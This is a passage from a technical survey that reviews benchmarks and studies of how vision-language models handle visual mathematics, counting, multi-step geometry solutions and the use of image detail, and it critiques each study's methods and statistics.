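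Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model, still answered only 60.3% of the questions correctly on *SABRE*, a benchmark of 1,392 images (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It scored between 70.3% and 90.0% on four other tests in which the picture conflicts with expectations or misleading cues. Its highest score was on VLind-Bench, which also checks separately whether a model knows the usual fact and can recognise the objects in the picture. Accuracy therefore varies a lot with the kind of question, and counting seems to be among the harder kinds.

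Lan and colleagues also built a benchmark of their own, SABRE-Prior, from generated and edited pictures. It has four parts with 100 cases each:

- unexpected objects, such as a toaster in place of a laboratory microscope
- unexpected materials, such as a ceramic mug with a furry surface
- unusual numbers of parts, such as a chair with five legs
- questions that the picture can't answer, such as what is inside a closed box

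| Model | Objects (%) | Materials (%) | Number of parts (%) | Unanswerable (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 40 | 17 | 58 | 31.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7 | 52 | 17 | 17 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 | 46 | 14 | 29 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 52 | 26 | 11 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 28 | 20 | 23 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4 | 28 | 16 | 23 | 17.8 |

*Scores on SABRE-Prior from Lan and colleagues.*

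These scores are low mainly because of how the questions were chosen. Lan and colleagues first gave every candidate question to Gemini 3.5 Flash and discarded those it answered correctly. People then checked the rest and repaired faulty pictures, questions and answers. The selection did not use the other five models, but models tend to fail on the same items, so the filter would have lowered their scores too. The 60.3% on the older benchmark is a better guide to how often Gemini 3.5 Flash makes mistakes on altered pictures, because those pictures were not selected based on its errors.

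The scoring is also strict. For objects and materials, a model has to answer four yes-or-no questions correctly, two about the original picture and two about the edited one. Random guessing would get all four right about 6% of the time, and the six models averaged 4% on objects. The models very likely recognise objects better than chance generally, so the selected cases must be unusual, perhaps because the object is small or partly hidden.

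The models also had to answer without written reasoning, usually within 8 to 16 tokens. In Humanity's First Exam, more reasoning improved object counting by only about two points, so this restriction may matter less for counting chair legs than for the unanswerable questions, where a model has to notice that the wording assumes something the picture doesn't show.

To test whether the artificial pictures caused the errors, Lan and colleagues edited 20 real photographs in the same way. Gemini 3.5 Flash counted the parts correctly in six of them (30%), close to its 26% on the generated pictures. With only 20 photographs, though, its true accuracy on such photographs could be from about 15% to 52%.

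None of this establishes that expectations caused the errors. If a model miscounts the legs of a five-legged chair, the answer four fits an expectation and the answer six doesn't, but both count as wrong in an accuracy score. In a small additional test, the models had to count objects such as pens or oranges in crowded scenes, where there is no usual number to expect. No model got more than one of the 20 questions right. These questions had gone through the same filter, so the scores don't measure how well models count in general, but they show that questions selected this way can be very hard without any misleading expectation.

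### How much memorisation explains

The best evidence for memorisation is the content of models' errors. MetaMath-13B failed on slightly changed training problems, and o1-mini solved a new equation but then answered the question that went with the old one. The closest parallel in visual mathematics is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly gave 2π as the period of DynaMath's sine waves. Misreading the axis alone would produce various wrong periods, so a bias towards 2π probably contributed, even if Claude couldn't read the axis. The familiar-question errors in Humanity's First Exam suggest that such habits persist in models from late 2026.

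Strong models, however, do well on the most direct tests for stored answers. o1-mini's overall score did not fall when MATH problems were changed in simple ways, and the models in GeoLaux almost never gave an old answer. On Sci-ρ, GPT-5.4 made fewer errors when the numbers changed than with any other kind of change. When scores do fall on variants, as in GSM-Symbolic and DynaSolidGeo, harder arithmetic or a less readable figure could usually also explain the drop.

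There is therefore fairly strong evidence that recent models don't rely on memorised answers, at least on problems like these, but it doesn't show whether they answer from what is typical instead of what is in the image. A model can solve every renumbered geometry problem and still report four legs on a five-legged chair. SABRE-Prior can't reveal contamination, because its pictures were new.

Evidence that expectations cause errors in visual mathematics is still mostly indirect. A better test would pair each altered familiar figure with an unfamiliar one that is just as hard to read. An altered sine wave, for example, could be paired with an irregular repeating curve that has the same period and is drawn on the same axes. If a model reads the period of the irregular curve correctly but answers 2π for the altered sine wave, an inability to read the period from a graph can't explain the error.

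## Following errors through many steps

A long solution gives a model many chances to make a mistake, and a wrong final answer doesn't show where the mistake happened. If a model gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. A model that is 98% reliable per step gets all of ten steps right 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), while one that is 95% reliable does so 60% of the time.

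Real errors are not independent. In the triangle problem, a model that misreads the 45° angle at B as 35° also gets angle ADC and the angle at C wrong, so one mistake produces three false statements. Anyone who counted these as separate errors would underestimate how often the model completes a solution without an error.

A model can also correct an arithmetic mistake. If it writes 45 + 35 = 70, it can find the error by adding again. It's much less likely to catch a misread label by rechecking its steps, because every later step agrees with the misreading. It would have to look at the figure again.

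### Accuracy and solution length in GeoLaux

Fu and colleagues built GeoLaux mainly to study long solutions, and the test with changed numbers was a side experiment. They first released the benchmark in August 2025 and have updated it since. It has 2,186 plane geometry problems, made up of 1,418 calculations and 768 proofs. A step is one "because … therefore" pair in the official solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided the solutions into steps, and people checked the result. The average solution has 6.5 steps and the longest has 24.

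The team tested 23 models from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini graded each solution using the official one as a reference, but accepted other valid methods. It judged each step separately as right or wrong. A solution counts as fully correct if the answer and every step are right.

| Model | 1–4 steps (%) | 5–8 steps (%) | 9–12 steps (%) | 13–24 steps (%) | Right answers, all lengths (%) | Right answers with a faulty step (%) |
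|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.9 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 50.0 | 91.2 | 15 |
| OpenAI o3 | 83.9 | 80.9 | 73.2 | 53.6 | 92.4 | 15 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 86.2 | 74.4 | 66.4 | 48.8 | 90.3 | 16 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 78.3 | 70.3 | 70.2 | 63.4 | 92.8 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 69.8 | 52.5 | 46.2 | 33.5 | 81.7 | 31 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.9 | 48.5 | 31.8 | 20.1 | 83.7 | 38 |
| InternVL3-78B | 37.6 | 11.0 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 59.6 | 68 |
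| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.0 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 57.6 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 14.7 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 46.1 | 85 |

*Selected results from Fu and colleagues. The four columns by length give the share of fully correct solutions. The last column is the share of right answers whose solution has a faulty step, calculated from the overall scores. o3 ran on a subset of 330 problems.*

The share of fully correct solutions fell by more than half from the shortest problems to the longest for 18 of the 23 models, including all 13 that answer without a long chain of thought. The five models with smaller drops were o1, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the thinking version of Qwen3-VL.

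Compounding errors alone would produce drops of about this size. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 86% of three-step solutions and 44% of 16-step solutions. If we guess that the shortest problems average three steps and the longest 16, each model's score on the longest should equal its score on the shortest raised to the power 16/3. This predicts 0.5% for InternVL3-78B, which scored 0.6%, and 45% for the thinking version of Qwen3-VL, which scored 48.8%. For o4-mini it predicts 27%, far below the actual 63.4%.

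On the longest problems, no model in the table scored clearly below this prediction, so the scores provide no evidence that models become less reliable per step as solutions get longer. But a mixture of easy and hard problems makes accuracy fall more slowly than the formula predicts, which could hide a real decline. The scores for the longest problems are also imprecise, especially for o3, whose percentages are consistent with a group of only 28 problems.

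Fu and colleagues also calculated a quality score that gives early steps more weight. With sᵢ = 1 for a correct step and 0 for a faulty one, it starts from

weighted score = Σᵢ sᵢ e^(−i/n) / Σᵢ e^(−i/n)

and then stretches the scale to separate the models. A three-step solution with a mistake in the middle has a weighted score of 0.68. Models without a long chain of thought scored much lower, from which the team infers that they also go wrong earlier. This doesn't follow, since additional mistakes anywhere in a solution lower the score too.

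### Right answers from faulty solutions

On GeoLaux, about one in seven of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers included a faulty step, close to its rate on DynaSolidGeo. For GPT-4o, the share was six in seven.

The grader's errors affect these figures. In a manual check of 1,000 solutions by three models, o4-mini judged 97.2% of the steps correctly. If its errors are independent, it misjudges at least one step in about 17% of solutions with six or seven steps (1 − 0.972^6.5 ≈ 0.17). If most of these errors were correct steps marked wrong, they could explain nearly all of the faulty solutions behind Gemini's right answers, but only a small part of GPT-4o's. The check didn't include o4-mini's grading of its own solutions, though o4-mini's share of faulty solutions is no lower than that of the other leading models.

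Proofs also widen the gap, because the question states the conclusion and a model can reach it even through faulty reasoning. In one problem, two angles are supplementary (they add up to 180°), and the task is to prove that chords CG and CH are equal. o3 took the sum to be 90°, deduced that a triangle in the figure was isosceles and right-angled, and still concluded that CG = CH.

Nearly all the models produced fully correct solutions more often on multiple-choice questions than on proofs. Fu and colleagues suggest that answer options encourage careful work, while a stated conclusion encourages shortcuts. The o3 proof fits this explanation, but the two formats were compared using different problems, so the multiple-choice questions may simply have been easier. Testing the explanation would require giving models the same problem in both forms.

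### Adding a line to the figure

In 41.8% of GeoLaux problems, the official solution adds an auxiliary line to the figure. In 580 problems the line only joins existing points, while in 334 it is a new construction, such as a perpendicular or an angle bisector. Most models did worse on these problems, especially those with more complex lines.

Fu and colleagues gave five models 140 such problems, each in its original form and in a second form that described the official line in words and showed it in the figure. The models could use the line or not.

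| Model | Added a line, original (%) | Added a line, with suggestion (%) | Fully correct with a line, original (%) | Fully correct with a line, with suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6 | 83.6 | 72.5 | 82.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 10.0 | 41.4 | 57.1 | 72.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 6.4 | 56.4 | 33.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.6 | 56.4 | 35.6 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 17.9 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

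*Results from Fu and colleagues. The last two columns count only solutions that added a line.*

The team concludes that models rarely identify when an auxiliary line is needed and often choose a poor one. The low rates in the first column are weak evidence of this, because a solver can often do without the line. o3 and o4-mini frequently placed the figure in a coordinate system and calculated lengths from the coordinates, and they weren't clearly less accurate on problems with auxiliary lines. Suggesting the line lowered o3's overall score, perhaps because it disrupted this method.

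The last two columns cover different sets of problems, so they aren't enough to tell whether the models' own lines were poor. Claude's 33.3% is also only three of nine solutions. Better evidence is that suggestions improved most models' scores when the team counted every problem, whether or not the model used the line.

### Splitting problems into their steps with We-Math

GeoLaux finds the faulty step in a finished solution. An older method is to ask about each step separately. For *We-Math*, Qiao, Tan and colleagues (2024) collected about 6,500 visual problems covering 67 mathematical concepts and had experts split the harder ones into one-step parts. Each later part supplies the correct result of the part before it. The triangle problem would have two parts, one asking for angle ADC and the other for the angle at C given that angle ADC is 80°.

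The smaller test set has 360 two-step and 165 three-step problems, along with their 1,215 parts. Every question is multiple choice, with an added "uncertain" option. The results on the parts and on the whole problem determine one of four categories:

| Parts | Whole problem | Category | GPT-4o | GPT-4V | LLaVA-NeXT-110B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one wrong | wrong | insufficient knowledge | 164 | 209 | 264 |
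| all right | wrong | inadequate generalisation | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| all right | right | complete mastery | 185 | 125 | 63 |
| at least one wrong | right | rote memorisation | 96 | 115 | 122 |

*Number of problems in each category, out of 525, from Qiao and colleagues.*

The names imply more than the test can establish, because a model can fail a part by misreading the figure rather than by lacking knowledge. *Simple Vision-Language Math Reasoning via Rendered Text* (Skripkin, Goncharova and Kuznetsov, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on one-step questions was 86.6% for units but only 39.1% for angles and lengths. Qiao and colleagues themselves attribute the trouble with angles and lengths to imprecise visual measurement.

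The "rote memorisation" label is even less certain. A model may know the method but slip on one part, or fail a part but guess the right option on the whole problem. LLaVA-1.6-7B got 19% of the whole problems right, which guessing alone could produce, yet 89% of these right answers count as rote memorisation. Qiao and colleagues therefore added a looser rule, under which a two-step problem counts as mastered if the model solves the whole problem and at least one part. Under this rule, the share of GPT-4o's right answers that count as rote memorisation fell from 34% to 1%. Because the share depends so heavily on the rule, it is poor evidence that models memorise answers.

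GPT-4o failed 30% of the problems whose parts it had all solved (80 of 265), compared with 38% for GPT-4V and 55% for LLaVA-NeXT-110B, so it was the best of the three at putting the steps together. The paper calls this kind of failure inadequate generalisation and describes it as GPT-4o's main remaining challenge, because GPT-4o had more such failures than any other model. But a model can only fail in this way on a problem whose parts it has all solved, as with integration errors in MathLens, and GPT-4o had the most such problems.

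GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72.8% on single steps to 58.1% on two-step problems and 43.6% on three-step problems. Compounding the single-step error rate would give a slightly steeper fall, to 53.1% and 38.6%. Lucky guesses after a wrong step probably account for some of the difference. As in GeoLaux, errors on individual steps are enough to explain why accuracy declines on longer problems.

Newer models score much higher. In February 2026, Alibaba Cloud listed 87.9% for its largest Qwen3.5 model, 86.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 79.0% for GPT-5.2 and 70.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. By June, LLM Stats' *We-Math* page listed 89.0% for Qwen3.6 Plus.

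It isn't clear how these scores compare with those from 2024, since neither page specifies which rule was used. GPT-4o scores 42.9% under the strict rule, 60.6% under the loose one and about 67% if every question counts equally. *DyCo-RL* (2026) reports strict scores, while *Insight-V++* reports loose ones, including 79.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model. That equals GPT-5.2's score in Alibaba's table, which would be surprising if Alibaba had also used the loose rule.

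### Symbolic and numerical mistakes

A mistake is symbolic if the model uses a wrong theorem or relation, and numerical if only a value is wrong. Numerical mistakes include bad arithmetic, misread values and mixed-up units.

One of o3's solutions in GeoLaux contains a symbolic mistake. In the problem, AE is a diameter of a circle, and its extension meets the tangent at B at point D. C is another point on the circle, angle BCE is 25°, and the task is to find angle ABD. o3 correctly calculated that arc BE is 2 × 25 = 50° and that the shorter arc from A to B is 180 − 50 = 130°. It then applied the theorem that the angle between a tangent and a chord is half the arc inside the angle, and answered 130 / 2 = 65°. But the arc inside angle ABD is the longer one, which passes through E and measures 180 + 50 = 230°, so the answer is 115°. The mistake would recur with other numbers. If angle BCE were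 30°, using the shorter arc would give 60° instead of 120°.

A school problem shows how a numerical mistake carries through to the final answer. Mark has 14 buttons, gets three times as many from a friend and then gives away half of his total. He should have 14 + 42 = 56 buttons and keep 28. GPT-4o-mini received a partial solution that set up the problem correctly but contained the false sum 42 + 14 = 54. It correctly took half of 54 and answered 27.

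Published error counts don't separate the two kinds cleanly. Fu and colleagues sort errors into figure comprehension, knowledge, calculation and logic, and show the shares only in a chart. Figure comprehension and logic were the main problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no calculation errors. But one of their examples of a calculation error is a symbolic mistake, in which Gemini concluded from AE/DE = BE/CE that DE/BE = CE/AE. The equation actually implies AE × CE = DE × BE.

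Calculation mistakes made up 18.9% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors on DynaMath and 7.7% of GPT-5.4's on Sci-ρ. Both studies group misread values with other misreadings of the figure, so these shares understate how many mistakes are numerical.

### False steps planted in a solution

The button problem comes from an experiment that tested whether models notice a mistake in earlier steps. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a solution and asked them to finish it. The problems came from GSM8K and had no figures, so the results apply only to text. For each kind of change, the models completed 100 problems both from a correct beginning and from an altered one. One change replaced a calculation's result with a false one. Another switched units partway, for example from minutes to seconds, without changing the quantity.

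| Model | Before false arithmetic (%) | With false arithmetic (%) | Before changed units (%) | With changed units (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 | 83 | 50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 | 85 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 | 87 | 80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 | 97 | 77 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99 | 96 | 100 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 | 99 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Average of 13 models | 96.4 | 78.4 | 94.8 | 86.2 |

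*Selected accuracy scores from Aravindan and Kejriwal.*

False arithmetic hurt small models most. Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B lost more than 55 points, while the larger models lost at most eight. Larger models often corrected the mistake. In one solution, someone with $7 less than $40 supposedly had $89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, changed it to $33 and got the right total.

Aravindan and Kejriwal measured the benefit of size with a robustness ratio:

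robustness = accuracy with the altered beginning / accuracy with the correct beginning

This ratio rose by 0.194 for false arithmetic and 0.065 for changed units with each tenfold increase in parameters. These slopes are rough because the sizes of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models are guesses.

Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that units remain a challenge even for the largest models. Their scores only partly support this. The eight largest models lost an average of 4.4 points with changed units and 3.9 with false arithmetic, which is nearly the same. The slope for units is shallower mainly because small models had fewer points to lose.

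Some of the unit errors may also come from the scoring. The altered beginnings are true, and Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that many questions don't name a unit, so an answer in seconds can be right and still be marked wrong. Other errors are real mistakes. When asked how many minutes it takes to wash some windows, GPT-4o-mini worked out 160 minutes but then answered 9,600, the number of seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided this kind of error in another problem by rejecting "10800 seconds" as incorrect and returning to 180 minutes, although the two are equal.

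Other changes reduced accuracy less, by an average of 2.8 points when the text attributed a false equation to the problem's author, 2.2 when it skipped steps and 0.4 when it added irrelevant ones.

The experiment probably overstates how well models recover from their own mistakes in visual problems. Many of the planted results are absurd, such as 9 × 4 = 15, and a model can detect them by redoing the arithmetic, which would not reveal a misread angle. A model may also treat a partial solution in the prompt as something it was told to continue, and check it less carefully than it would its own work.

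### Is length itself the difficulty?

Long exam problems may have denser figures than short ones, and may need rarer theorems or auxiliary lines. Fu and colleagues don't control for any of these differences when they compare lengths, so GeoLaux can't show how much of the decline comes from length alone. *Fragile Thoughts* uses solutions of three to ten steps but doesn't compare shorter ones with longer ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length either. *We-Math 2.0* (2025) introduces a benchmark that varies both the knowledge a problem needs and the number of steps, which at least lets researchers compare lengths within a topic.

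The original We-Math comes closer to a control, because the parts of a problem need the same theorems as the whole. On the 80 problems where GPT-4o solved every part but not the whole, an unfamiliar theorem is unlikely to have caused the failure. Random error is a more likely cause, and Qiao and colleagues don't report repeated runs of the same questions that could rule it out. The problems also have at most three steps, far fewer than the longest in GeoLaux.

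Scores on multi-step visual tasks were still well below 100% in late 2026. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists about 71% for both Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra on Chartography, a test of specialised professional charts. But the test combines perception, professional knowledge and multi-step reasoning in one score, so it doesn't measure the effect of the number of steps.

ChemArgus has the best-controlled test of a recent model, changing the number of steps but keeping the chemistry and figures the same. When Claude Opus 5 had to carry its own results forward, its score fell about 11 points with the figures but hardly at all with written descriptions. If long chains were hard in themselves, the score should have fallen with the descriptions too. Perhaps the model misread details in the figures that later parts depended on, or used the image less as its reasoning grew longer.

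## How models look at the figure and what they lose

To tell whether a model misread a figure or stopped using it, researchers look inside the model or change the image while it works. A detail can go missing at three points. In the triangle problem, the encoder might lose the tick marks on AD and DC, and no later part of the model could recover them. Or the encoder might keep them, but the language model might fail to find or use them. Or the language model might rely more and more on its own text as the chain of thought grows, and never go back to the figure to correct a mistake.

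Some of the evidence is only correlational, such as the finding that a model that miscounts sides also represents two shapes similarly. Other studies provide causal evidence by changing one thing, such as the image or one part of the model, and measuring the effect on the answers. Most studies of both kinds use open models, because outsiders can't inspect or alter the inner workings of closed ones.

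### Does the encoder lose the detail?

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known failures of visual perception. It tested four models on seven tasks with lines, circles and other simple shapes. The models averaged 58%, compared with 24% for random guessing. GPT-4o correctly counted the intersections of two lines (none, one or two) only 42% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, scored 75% on that task and 78% overall.

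Crowding caused many of these errors. When the team moved overlapping circles apart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting them rose from 66% to 100%. Familiar images seem to have contributed too. In 99.7% of the cases where Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a pattern of more than five circles, it answered "five", probably because the pattern resembled the Olympic logo.

The title suggests that the models couldn't see the shapes, but the team's own probes point elsewhere. A linear probe is a very simple classifier. It takes the vector v that the encoder produces for an image and calculates

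score = w · v + b

The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on images with known answers. If the score then predicts whether two circles overlap in new images, the encoder must have kept that information. Probes on the encoders of two small open models were at least 99.47% accurate at detecting overlapping circles and counting intersections. This information was still present after the connecting network.

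This shows that the encoders in those two models capture the information needed for those two tasks. It doesn't cover the other five tasks, and a probe has an advantage over the full model because it trains on the exact question. But another comparison also suggests that the language model contributes to the failures. Two versions of LLaVA-OneVision use the same encoder design, and the one with a 72-billion-parameter language model was much better at naming a circled letter than the one with a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

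In *Forgotten Polygons*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion. They asked 13 models to name regular polygons and count their sides. GPT-4o named heptagons correctly 92% of the time but counted their seven sides correctly only 58% of the time, and most open models almost never got the heptagon right. Yet when asked in words, all the underlying language models could say how many sides a heptagon has.

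Rudman and colleagues blame the encoder because similar polygons get similar vectors. In LLaVA-OneVision, 99.1% of a triangle's 20 nearest neighbours were other triangles, while only 41.1% of a heptagon's neighbours were heptagons. Most of the rest were hexagons and octagons.

This evidence is correlational, and the model's answers contradict the conclusion. LLaVA-OneVision named every hexagon and octagon correctly, so its encoder must keep enough detail to separate them, even though their vectors overlap in the team's plots. Vectors also reflect size, colour and rotation, so those of two different shapes can be close together and still encode the number of sides. With six equally common shapes, random neighbours would be heptagons about 17% of the time, so the 41.1% shows that some information about the shape survived. A linear probe for the number of sides would be a better test.

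### What the language model leaves unused

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared encoders directly with the full models built on them. In one task, a photograph has a dot on some part of an object, such as an animal's left leg. A second photograph has dots labelled A to D, and the task is to find the one on the matching part. The team took the encoder's vector u at the reference dot and its vector v at each option, and chose the option with the highest

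cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

This direct readout uses no language model. The team also gave the full model the same pictures with a written question, and ran it with a blank image. They did this for four encoders, each joined to the same language model, Vicuna, and left the encoders unchanged during training.

| Task | Encoder alone (%) | Full model (%) | Full model, blank image (%) |
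|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the same point in two views | 67.6 | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| Matching similar parts of objects | 43.5 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Matching parts with the same use | 33.4 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
| Which object is closer | 86.2 | 64.5 | 60.5 |
| Matching art styles | 73.1 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| Finding the odd object out | 54.3 | 31.9 | 31.0 |

*Averages over the four encoders, calculated from the results of Fu and colleagues.*

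On most of the tasks, the full models did about as well without the pictures as with them. The same readout still worked on vectors from the connecting network and most layers of the language model, so those vectors still contained the useful detail. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found a similar pattern for separating objects from their background, except that the information dropped steeply in the last third of the language model.

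However, the comparison favours the encoder. For the matching tasks, the researchers gave the readout the positions of the dots, so it only had to compare five vectors. The full model had to find the dots and their letters and work out what to compare. The probes in MathLens have the same advantage over a model solving a full geometry problem.

To find which component limited performance, Fu and colleagues trained the encoder, the connecting network and the language model separately on 5,000 examples per task, with the same number of adjustable parameters each time. Training the language model helped most. It also increased the model's attention to the labelled dots and reduced its bias towards certain answer letters. Adjusting only the prompt made little difference.

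This is causal evidence about which part benefits most from training, but that part may be the easiest to teach rather than the one that caused the failures. The tasks also use photographs, and the models are older and weaker than those of 2026.

Two studies using other interventions support the same explanation. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used a model's deeper layers to locate the relevant part of an image, then masked attention to highlight that part. This raised accuracy in four model families without retraining. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), models did better on named shapes than on unnamed ones, although probes found enough detail to solve the task in both cases. Teaching the models made-up names for the unnamed shapes closed much of the gap. If this applies to diagrams, a model may use "angle ABD" more reliably than a bend in a curve that no common word describes.

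The division of work between the vision encoder and the language model isn't fixed, though. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) blocked some of the attention that enriches the visual tokens in three models and found that the language model could largely compensate, so a weak encoder doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

*Forgotten Polygons* also reports an experiment that fits poorly with its own conclusion about encoders. Rudman and colleagues wrote a random letter beside each side of a shape and told the model to go through the letters before counting. On a heptagon, this prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 7% to 93%. On a shape with 15 labelled sides, accuracy rose from 3% to 96%, so the model wasn't just answering seven every time. The labelled pictures were the same under both prompts, so the improvement came from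 how GPT-4o used them.

The labels made a difference too. Without them, GPT-4o scored only 41% on the heptagon and 1% on the other shape with step-by-step prompting. Reading seven letters is also easier than following an outline and noticing each corner. On MathVerse, where many diagrams already have labels, a similar prompt improved GPT-4o's score by less than five points over ordinary step-by-step prompting.

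### Does the image fade as the reasoning grows?

A model with a long chain of thought might read the figure well at first and gradually stop using it. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* with QVQ-72B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. They first excluded the 30.9% of MathVista questions that the model could answer without an image. They had it solve the rest with the image and divided each solution into eight equal parts. Then they kept only the beginning of each solution, deleted the image and made the model finish from its own text.

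Removing the image near the start of the model's reasoning lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but removing it halfway through lowered accuracy only from 43.1% to 40.9%. Sun and colleagues call this visual forgetting and conclude that the model relies too much on its own text in the later stages.

The experiment shows that the image had little effect on the second half of the reasoning, which is not necessarily a fault. Someone who has copied 45°, 35° and AD = DC from the triangle can also finish the problem without the figure. Relying on the text does harm only if the text contains a mistake that a second look at the figure would have corrected.

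Sun and colleagues also found that the share of attention on the image fell as the solution grew. This is correlational, and some decline is inevitable. Attention weights add up to 1, so every new word competes with the image. If a model spread its attention evenly over 784 visual tokens, 100 tokens of question and t tokens of its own reasoning, the image's share would be

784 / (884 + t)

If a model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the figure's share would be 89% at the start and 16% after 4,000 tokens, even if the model had no tendency to forget. Real models don't spread attention evenly, but a falling share alone doesn't show that they have stopped using the figure.

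Sun and colleagues reinserted a compressed copy of the image halfway through the model's reasoning, along with a prompt to look again. In a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on long worked examples, this raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 38.3% to 41.0%. In a model that had also seen repeated images during training, it raised the average from 41.4% to 43.2%. Showing the image again therefore seems to help a little, although part of the gain could come from the extra prompt and the new image description that the model writes in response.

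*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* directly tests whether a model notices when its text conflicts with the figure. The researchers made 800 pairs of similar images with different answers to the same question. After a model reasoned about one image, they secretly swapped in the other and added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning. This is like changing the 45° at B to 65° just before the model rechecks its work.

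Most models continued as if the image had not changed. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B scored 88.8% when it was given only the new image, but 34.1% when that image replaced an earlier one. The 32-billion-parameter thinking model lost 48.3 points, while the version without long reasoning lost 17.9. But when the request to look again came from the user in a new message, the 235-billion-parameter model's score recovered to 85.4%. The earlier reasoning was still in its context, so the length of that reasoning alone can't have prevented the model from reading the new image.

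These causal results show that when a model writes that it will recheck the figure, the statement often has little effect. They may overstate how much this matters in normal use. Images rarely change during a solution, so a model can usually rely on its earlier reading. And a model that misreads a small label once may misread it again, however carefully it rechecks.

### Tasks that need repeated looking

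Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, built a benchmark, ActiveVision, from tasks that people solve by moving their eyes over an image many times. It has 17 tasks in three groups:

- scanning, such as counting the closed loops in a tangle of ropes
- tracing, such as listing the labelled points along a winding curve in order
- comparing, such as counting the shapes that exactly match a template

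A program drew each puzzle with irregular shapes and positions that no short description could capture, and recorded the correct answer. An image generator then turned the drawing into a realistic photograph, for example of stones joined by footprints. Models had to give the exact answer without tools. Three people took the same test and needed about half a minute per question.

| | Scanning (of 25) | Tracing (of 25) | Comparing (of 35) | Overall (%) |
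|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23.7 | 25 | 33 | 96.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.4 |

*Correct answers on ActiveVision in July 2026, from Zhang and colleagues, with each model at its highest reasoning setting.*

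The benchmark has only 85 questions, five per task. GPT-5.5's true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be from 6% to 19%, and Claude Fable 5's from 1% to 10%, so the scores don't reliably rank the models. The gap between the models and people is far too large for chance to explain. The human scores suggest that the image generator rarely spoiled a puzzle.

GPT-5.5 got two questions right (2.4%) in a question-only control and two with the images when its reasoning was switched off, so without reasoning the images brought no measurable benefit. The highest reasoning setting raised its score to nine, at almost a hundred times the cost per question. Claude Fable 5 didn't improve when its cost rose 31-fold. Humanity's First Exam likewise found that more reasoning helped less with pictures than with symbols.

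Fading attention probably doesn't explain most of these failures, because GPT-5.5 did worst when it had no long reasoning to draw its attention from the image. On three tracing tasks, most answers also went wrong within the first step or two, and no model completed any path. On the counting tasks, models missed a larger share of the objects when there were more to count.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many real differences each model missed on two of the comparison tasks. GPT-5.5 missed 73% without reasoning. At its three highest reasoning settings, it missed all of them and nearly always answered that nothing differed. More reasoning made it less likely to report a difference and did not help it find real ones.

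### Agents that write their own vision code

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same questions to three coding agents, which could write programs to analyse an image, crop it and view the results. Claude Code with Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the questions, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 37.6% and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 solved 24.7%.

Fable 5 went from three correct answers without tools to 43 with them on the same images, so its low score without tools can't be due to illegible pictures or an inability to plan a solution. The agents also looked at cropped or processed images about 20 times per question, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of code from the benefit of looking more closely.

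Tools helped most with comparisons, where a program can cut out a template and measure it. Tracing remained hard. Fable 5 answered 10 of 25 questions correctly, Opus 4.8 answered three and GPT-5.5 answered one. No agent solved any of the questions about tangled loops.

One failure shows how an exact method can give a wrong answer. The task was to count the enclosed regions in a network drawn on cobblestones. In a connected network whose lines don't cross, Euler's formula gives

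enclosed regions = edges − nodes + 1

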